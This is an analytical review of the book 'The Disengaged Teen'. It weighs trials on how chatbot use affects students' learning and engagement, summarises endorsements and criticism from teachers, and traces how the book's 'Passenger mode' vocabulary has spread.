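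The research supports Winthrop's concern that AI makes students' essays more alike. It less strongly supports her claim that AI undermines their creative thinking, because a student who submits a conventional essay written with AI's help may still be able to write an unusual one alone. To test that claim, researchers have to see what students can do after they stop using AI.

### What students learn when they use AI

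Several recent trials have done this for academic skills. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed them for Stanford University in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). From a repository of 1,686 papers, they found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, and many of those were about college students. They concluded that students are more likely to benefit from AI that explains something new to them than from AI that does their work, although neither use helps consistently.

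Two of the studies Anderson and Winthrop describe fit their argument well. In one, a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 Turkish high school students, those who practiced math with a standard chatbot got better practice grades but did 17 percent worse on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced the harm.

Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on a math platform used by American students from fifth grade through college. After ChatGPT's release, older students working without supervision spent less time on problems they could easily type into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering text-based ones correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to graph-based ones. The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, so the evidence is less direct than a trial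 would provide, but it comes closest to showing the coasting that Anderson and Winthrop fear.

Other results suggest that friction isn't always good. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from a chatbot. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others first got encouragement and hints. The hints made students feel that they were working harder and more independently, but the students who got immediate explanations scored higher afterward.

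Winthrop's advice to think first and use AI later also lacks firm support. Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 97 graduate students to write hints for debugging computer code. Some could use AI whenever they wanted, some only after submitting their own hints, and some not at all. The three groups' scores on a later test did not differ significantly. The task was very different from writing an essay as a teenager, so the advice may still be right for writing.

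The research also doesn't divide neatly between narrow and wide tools. Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic. Those with generative AI knew more than those with traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who used AI mainly for explanations than among those who used it mainly to draft essays, but students chose how to use it, so these two groups may have differed in other ways. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a math program for 6,997 American middle school students. The tutor was a narrow tool, but it slowed students' practice and did not improve their learning overall.

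The best results with school students come from a trial in Sierra Leone by Google and Fab AI. For eight weeks, teachers used a Gemini tutoring tool in half of their math lessons with students in grades 7 and 8, and scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than with ordinary teaching. The teachers also set objectives, and students worked in pairs and discussed the material as a class, so the AI may not account for all of the gain. A World Bank trial of after-school tutoring in Nigeria, which Walker and colleagues do not list, also found gains when teachers guided students' use of a chatbot. Neither trial shows what happens when a teenager uses a chatbot alone at home.

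David Deming, an economist at Harvard, reads the research more optimistically than Winthrop does. He reviewed 75 studies in *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), of which 49 had broadly positive results, 16 were mixed or found no effect, and 10 were negative. This count gives a small, brief experiment the same weight as a large trial. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) also reports on an audit that found serious flaws in past summaries of this research.

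Deming and Winthrop disagree less than you would expect from the numbers. Deming thinks AI can be an excellent tutor for students who do their own thinking first, but that most classrooms either accept it without clear guidelines or ban it with no way to enforce the ban. He calls this the worst way to use AI. Winthrop's warnings are also mostly about unguided use.

### Whether AI changes students' engagement

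Test scores cannot show how chatbots affect agency, because a student can learn less from a chatbot without becoming more passive. A few of the trials did measure motivation or engagement. Kao and colleagues (2025) studied 90 tenth graders in Taiwan and found that those who worked with a chatbot that asked them questions reported more engagement and confidence than those who got feedback from classmates or no extra help. The chatbot group also scored higher on critical thinking.

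Sungu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on motivation when teachers used AI. In a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in Türkiye, they gave some of the teachers a chatbot for planning lessons and other tasks. Those teachers' students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody told them their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores did not change. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to generate materials, which they accepted with little revision. The trial suggests that adults can coast with AI too and that students may suffer for it, which complicates Winthrop's view that saving teachers time is one of the benefits of narrow use.

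No study in Walker and colleagues' review is known to have measured students' Passenger, Achiever, Resister and Explorer modes before and after they used AI. The Brookings–Transcend survey doesn't provide this data either, because it ended in March 2024 and included no questions about AI. The claim that chatbots are creating more Passengers is therefore a prediction. Research on shortcuts gives it some support, but there is almost no evidence of lasting changes in agency. Researchers could test the claim by giving some students access to chatbots for a school year and measuring, before and after, how often they ask questions, suggest ideas and pursue their own goals.

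## How the book was received

Most public comment on *The Disengaged Teen* has been favorable, but much of it comes from people who agreed to endorse the book or from interviews in which Anderson and Winthrop explained it themselves. There are few independent reviews. The most substantial criticism comes from teachers, several of whom think students need a lot of knowledge before they can explore.

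### Endorsements

The book's endorsements show what prominent readers liked about it, but not whether it is right, since publishers print only favorable ones. On Anderson and Winthrop's website, the psychologist Adam Grant calls the book "engaging, evidence-based, and practical," and Angela Duckworth, the psychologist who wrote *Grit*, calls it an "authoritative guide." In the British edition, David Yeager, who has written about motivating young people, praises its summaries of experiments and its scripts for talking to teenagers. Brookings lists several endorsements on its page for the book under the heading "Reviews," which makes them sound more independent than they are.

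Jennifer Fredricks, a psychology professor at Union College, has the most relevant expertise. She edited the *Handbook of Student Engagement Interventions*, one of the two handbooks Winthrop cited to the Senate. Fredricks praises the four modes as practical ways for parents to spot and change behavior that gets in the way of learning, but she does not claim that researchers have tested them. She also gave feedback on *The Disengagement Gap*, so she is more an informed colleague than an outside reviewer.

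Wendy Kopp, the founder of Teach For America, finds the book's case for parents' influence persuasive. As part of that case, Anderson and Winthrop report that across OECD countries, students whose parents asked several times a week what they had done at school scored 16 points higher in mathematics on PISA, the OECD's test, after adjusting for family background. But parents may ask more often when a child likes talking about school, so the comparison doesn't show that asking raises scores.

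### Press and broadcast coverage

*Kids check out of school as they get older*, a news story in The 74 about the survey and the book, quotes Nat Malkus of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He doubted that collecting more data and sending it to parents would be "a breakthrough." Parents already receive test results, he argued, and their impressions of their children's progress still don't match them. This is a good objection to Winthrop's proposal that schools survey students and share the results, but it matters less for the book, which mostly advises parents to listen to their own child.

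Podcast hosts tended to focus on practical advice. Getting Smart's *Jenny Anderson and Rebecca Winthrop on "The Disengaged Teen"* highlighted conversations about students' interests and autonomy-supportive teaching. Catlin Tucker, who highly recommends the book, said her interview covered why boys disengage more than girls and how AI and personalized learning could revive students' curiosity. The claim that boys disengage more is hard to reconcile with the Brookings–Transcend survey, in which gender made little difference.

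Ezra Klein, who interviewed Winthrop for his New York Times podcast, was more skeptical. He had done poorly in school himself and doubted whether schools can serve students like him. Anderson and Winthrop insist that "no kid is a lost cause," but their success stories can show only that some students recover. Tevin, the boy in Iowa who loved designing buildings, changed his attitude after moving to a different kind of program. Students like Tevin may need a different school, which is much harder to provide than a few hours of teacher training.

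Later interviewers were more interested in AI. In March 2026 Winthrop discussed the Brookings AI report on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the design of consumer technology. In a comment to the Center, one listener agreed with her that schools should allow only narrow, vetted uses of AI for now, but objected that she treats the design of chatbots as fixed. The listener wrote that a chatbot could respond to a pasted essay with a question instead of a polished version, but thought companies would do this only superficially unless regulation came first.

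### Independent reviews

In *Of Note*, a review for the Klingenstein Center, Gold (2026) found the book thought-provoking and useful to educators and school leaders. *The Disengaged Teen by Anderson and Winthrop* (Continuing the Conversation, 2025), a short notice on a book blog, called it worthwhile but warned that parents might find it emotionally difficult. One reader on StoryGraph, a site for rating books, would have preferred most of the material as a few podcast episodes and found the technology resources at the end most helpful.

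The fullest critical review is *Jenny Anderson and Rebecca Winthrop, The Disengaged Teen* by David Meskill (2026), a teacher who had spent years wondering why so few of his students seemed curious. He had blamed academic pressure and phones. He found that Anderson and Winthrop also stress pressure but see phones more as a response to disengagement than as its cause. Meskill admired how they combine stories, data and psychology, and planned to recommend the book widely and use some of its advice in his teaching.

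However, he asked how a teacher could make lessons relevant to the interests of 25 or 30 students. Almost every disengaged student in the book turns out to have a passionate interest, and he questioned whether most students do. He also thought teachers could make a subject interesting without starting from what students already care about.

The trials of autonomy-supportive teaching partly answer the question about class size. In the American high school trial, teachers had an average of 24 students each, and engagement rose. A teacher can offer a class three essay topics without knowing each student's hobbies. But the trial doesn't show that a teacher could tailor lessons to the interests of 24 students, which is the kind of attention some of the book's stories suggest.

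Meskill's doubt about passions is harder to answer. Anderson and Winthrop wanted to show how teenagers recover their interest in learning, and a teenager with a hidden passion makes a good story, so readers can't tell from the stories how common such passions are. If many students have no strong interest yet, adults need to introduce them to new subjects, and advice to follow the child's interests is less useful.

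### Whether exploring requires knowledge

Meskill's most important objection is that Anderson and Winthrop play down the teaching of knowledge. They favor skills, learning how to learn and "transcendent thinking," which means stepping back from a subject to ask about its causes and alternatives. Meskill thinks they make it sound as if students need only time and space to daydream, though he admits he is "being a little unfair." He sides with E. D. Hirsch, an American scholar who wants schools to teach a shared body of knowledge. A student who has never learned how the First World War began can't usefully wonder whether it was avoidable. Meskill also cites Maryanne Wolf, who writes about the science of reading, for the idea that reading transforms people because it gives them both new material and a chance to reflect on it.

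In their introduction, Anderson and Winthrop write that students don't sacrifice achievement by exploring, and that those who explore in classrooms that encourage agency get better grades and exam results. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Meskill, since those students may do well because their teachers also taught them the material thoroughly. The trials of autonomy-supportive teaching don't settle the matter either, because few measured academic achievement.

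A commenter under Anderson and Winthrop's 2026 essay for After Babel gives a better answer. The commenter, apparently one of the two because they refer to what "we" wrote in the book, says that knowledge "matters hugely", that students need a sequenced, challenging curriculum, and that teachers should explain why the knowledge is worth having. Winthrop argued similarly in the Senate, supporting efforts to help students master fundamental knowledge and saying that schools can increase agency without losing rigor.

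If that is their position, they and Meskill disagree more about when to teach knowledge and how much time to spend on it than about whether to teach it. Independent project work takes time that the teacher could otherwise use to explain new material.

Researchers could test this by teaching the same history unit in three ways. One group of classes would spend all its time on the content, a second would learn the content and then pursue its own questions, and a third would pursue its own questions from the start. Every student would take the same test of facts and then write about an unfamiliar problem from the same period. If Hirsch is right, the third group will reason worst, especially if its students knew little to begin with. If the second group reasoned better than the first, Anderson and Winthrop would have good evidence that students need room to explore, and Meskill could accept that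 result too. If the first group did best on both tasks, the case for spending teaching time on exploration would be much weaker.

### Objections from teachers and other readers

Several people who commented on the After Babel essay had tried this kind of teaching, though commenters are not a representative sample of teachers. One, with more than 18 years' experience in a very deprived area, had seen schools try project-based learning many times. The teacher wrote that it failed each time and left poor students even further behind.

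Another had worked in a high school program where students made films with full creative freedom and thorough instruction in the tools. Most groups did excellent work. The teachers then put the students who contributed least into their own group, which after three months had some unedited footage and no film. Neither a lack of freedom nor a lack of instruction can explain this failure, so the example is as much a problem for Hirsch's supporters as it is for Anderson and Winthrop.

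A former history teacher told a happier story about a class, mostly high achievers, that agreed to write and perform a play covering all of American history. To make time for it, the teacher packed five days of lessons into about two and a half, mostly by lecturing. The students listened closely because they wanted to get back to the play, and they scored higher than any other class in the school on the year-end test. The apparent author replied that this was an "amazing example of Explorer mode." It also involved a lot of direct instruction, so the two can go together. The play may not have raised the scores, though, because a class of high achievers might have come first anyway.

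The longest exchange was about whether interest or skill comes first. One reader had hated writing until a ninth-grade teacher explained how to structure a basic paragraph, and credited specific guidance rather than more autonomy. Someone who appeared to be the author replied that most students don't get interested that way and first need to know why the work matters. The reader answered that people often have to practice something, even grudgingly, until they are good enough to enjoy it. Self-determination theory gives this view some support, since competence is one of its three basic needs. Both routes probably work for some students, and a teacher can explain the purpose of a paragraph while teaching its structure.

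Other readers worried about what schools would do with the idea. One warned that administrators already use talk of "student autonomy" to justify classrooms where children sit in headphones and stare at screens. An English teacher on a district AI team liked the framework but argued that it depends on careful lesson design and paid training. Without them, "give students more agency" becomes one more demand teachers must meet alone. Both objections are good reasons to doubt that a school could get the same results as the trials just by announcing a policy, though neither counts against the trials themselves, in which teachers did receive training.

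Some teachers were skeptical, but one who had taught psychology and French in Canada for 38 years was certain that encouraging Explorer mode works. This teacher lets psychology students choose their own research topics and teach 70-minute lessons.

### Use by institutions

The College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) program, has promoted the framework to parents. It hosted an online session with Anderson and Winthrop in April 2026, and it offers parents a page of advice and a summary of the modes. It had also interviewed them for *Exploring a New Approach to Student Engagement*, in which Winthrop called for a move "from the age of achievement to the age of agency." The College Board is a surprising partner because Anderson and Winthrop told it they would like schools to give fewer standardized exams, though Winthrop praised AP Seminar, a course in which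 students research a topic of their choice.

Winthrop testified in a personal capacity about the four modes before the Senate committee in September 2025. Her invitation to testify doesn't mean that the senators accepted the framework or turned it into policy.

It is less clear how far schools have adopted the modes. Anderson and Winthrop list organizations that help schools create engaging programs, including Big Picture Learning, Transcend and 3DE Schools. These groups belong to a movement that Anderson and Winthrop say was already underway, so the groups' work is not evidence that schools are using the book.

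### How the vocabulary has spread

"Passenger mode" has spread further than the book's other terms, with help from Brookings. *Are students and workers ready for AI?* (Dews, Kinder and Winthrop, 2025) used it to introduce a podcast about AI, schools and jobs. A month later, *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article about the Brookings AI report, credited the term to "researchers" without naming the book. Anderson and Winthrop coined it for a problem much older than AI. But Roytburg introduced it just after describing how students hand work to AI, get better grades and become more dependent on it, so a reader could easily conclude that AI created Passenger mode.

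Other people have changed the meaning of the modes as they used them. A listener to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast wrote that teachers who fight AI are in Passenger mode, although active opposition sounds more like Resister mode. On After Babel, a film professor in Quebec thanked Anderson and Winthrop for the new terms, estimated that 70 percent of the university's film students were "Passengers," and said that students rarely changed mode before they graduated. This is close to the fixed labeling that Anderson and Winthrop warn against.

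The description of Achiever mode has also changed. The book's grid classes students in this mode as highly engaged, but the College Board's summary of its session with Anderson and Winthrop describes them as driven by pressure "rather than genuine engagement," and Anderson and Winthrop's own website refers to these students' "invisible" disengagement. A parent who hears only the newer description may worry about a hardworking child who is interested in her classes and wants good grades.

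### Whether anyone has tested the framework

No known published evaluation has tested whether students do better when their parents or teachers use the four modes. The College Board asked parents who attended its session for feedback to improve future events, but parents can find a session helpful even if nothing changes at home.

A proper test would randomly give some parents the book and others general advice, such as to nag less, listen more and take a child's interests seriously. Researchers would then ask both parents and teenagers what had changed, and check the teenagers' attendance and schoolwork. The comparison matters because Anderson and Winthrop's suggestions might work just as well without the four modes. The researchers should also find out whether parents had started labelling their child a Passenger, one of those modes.
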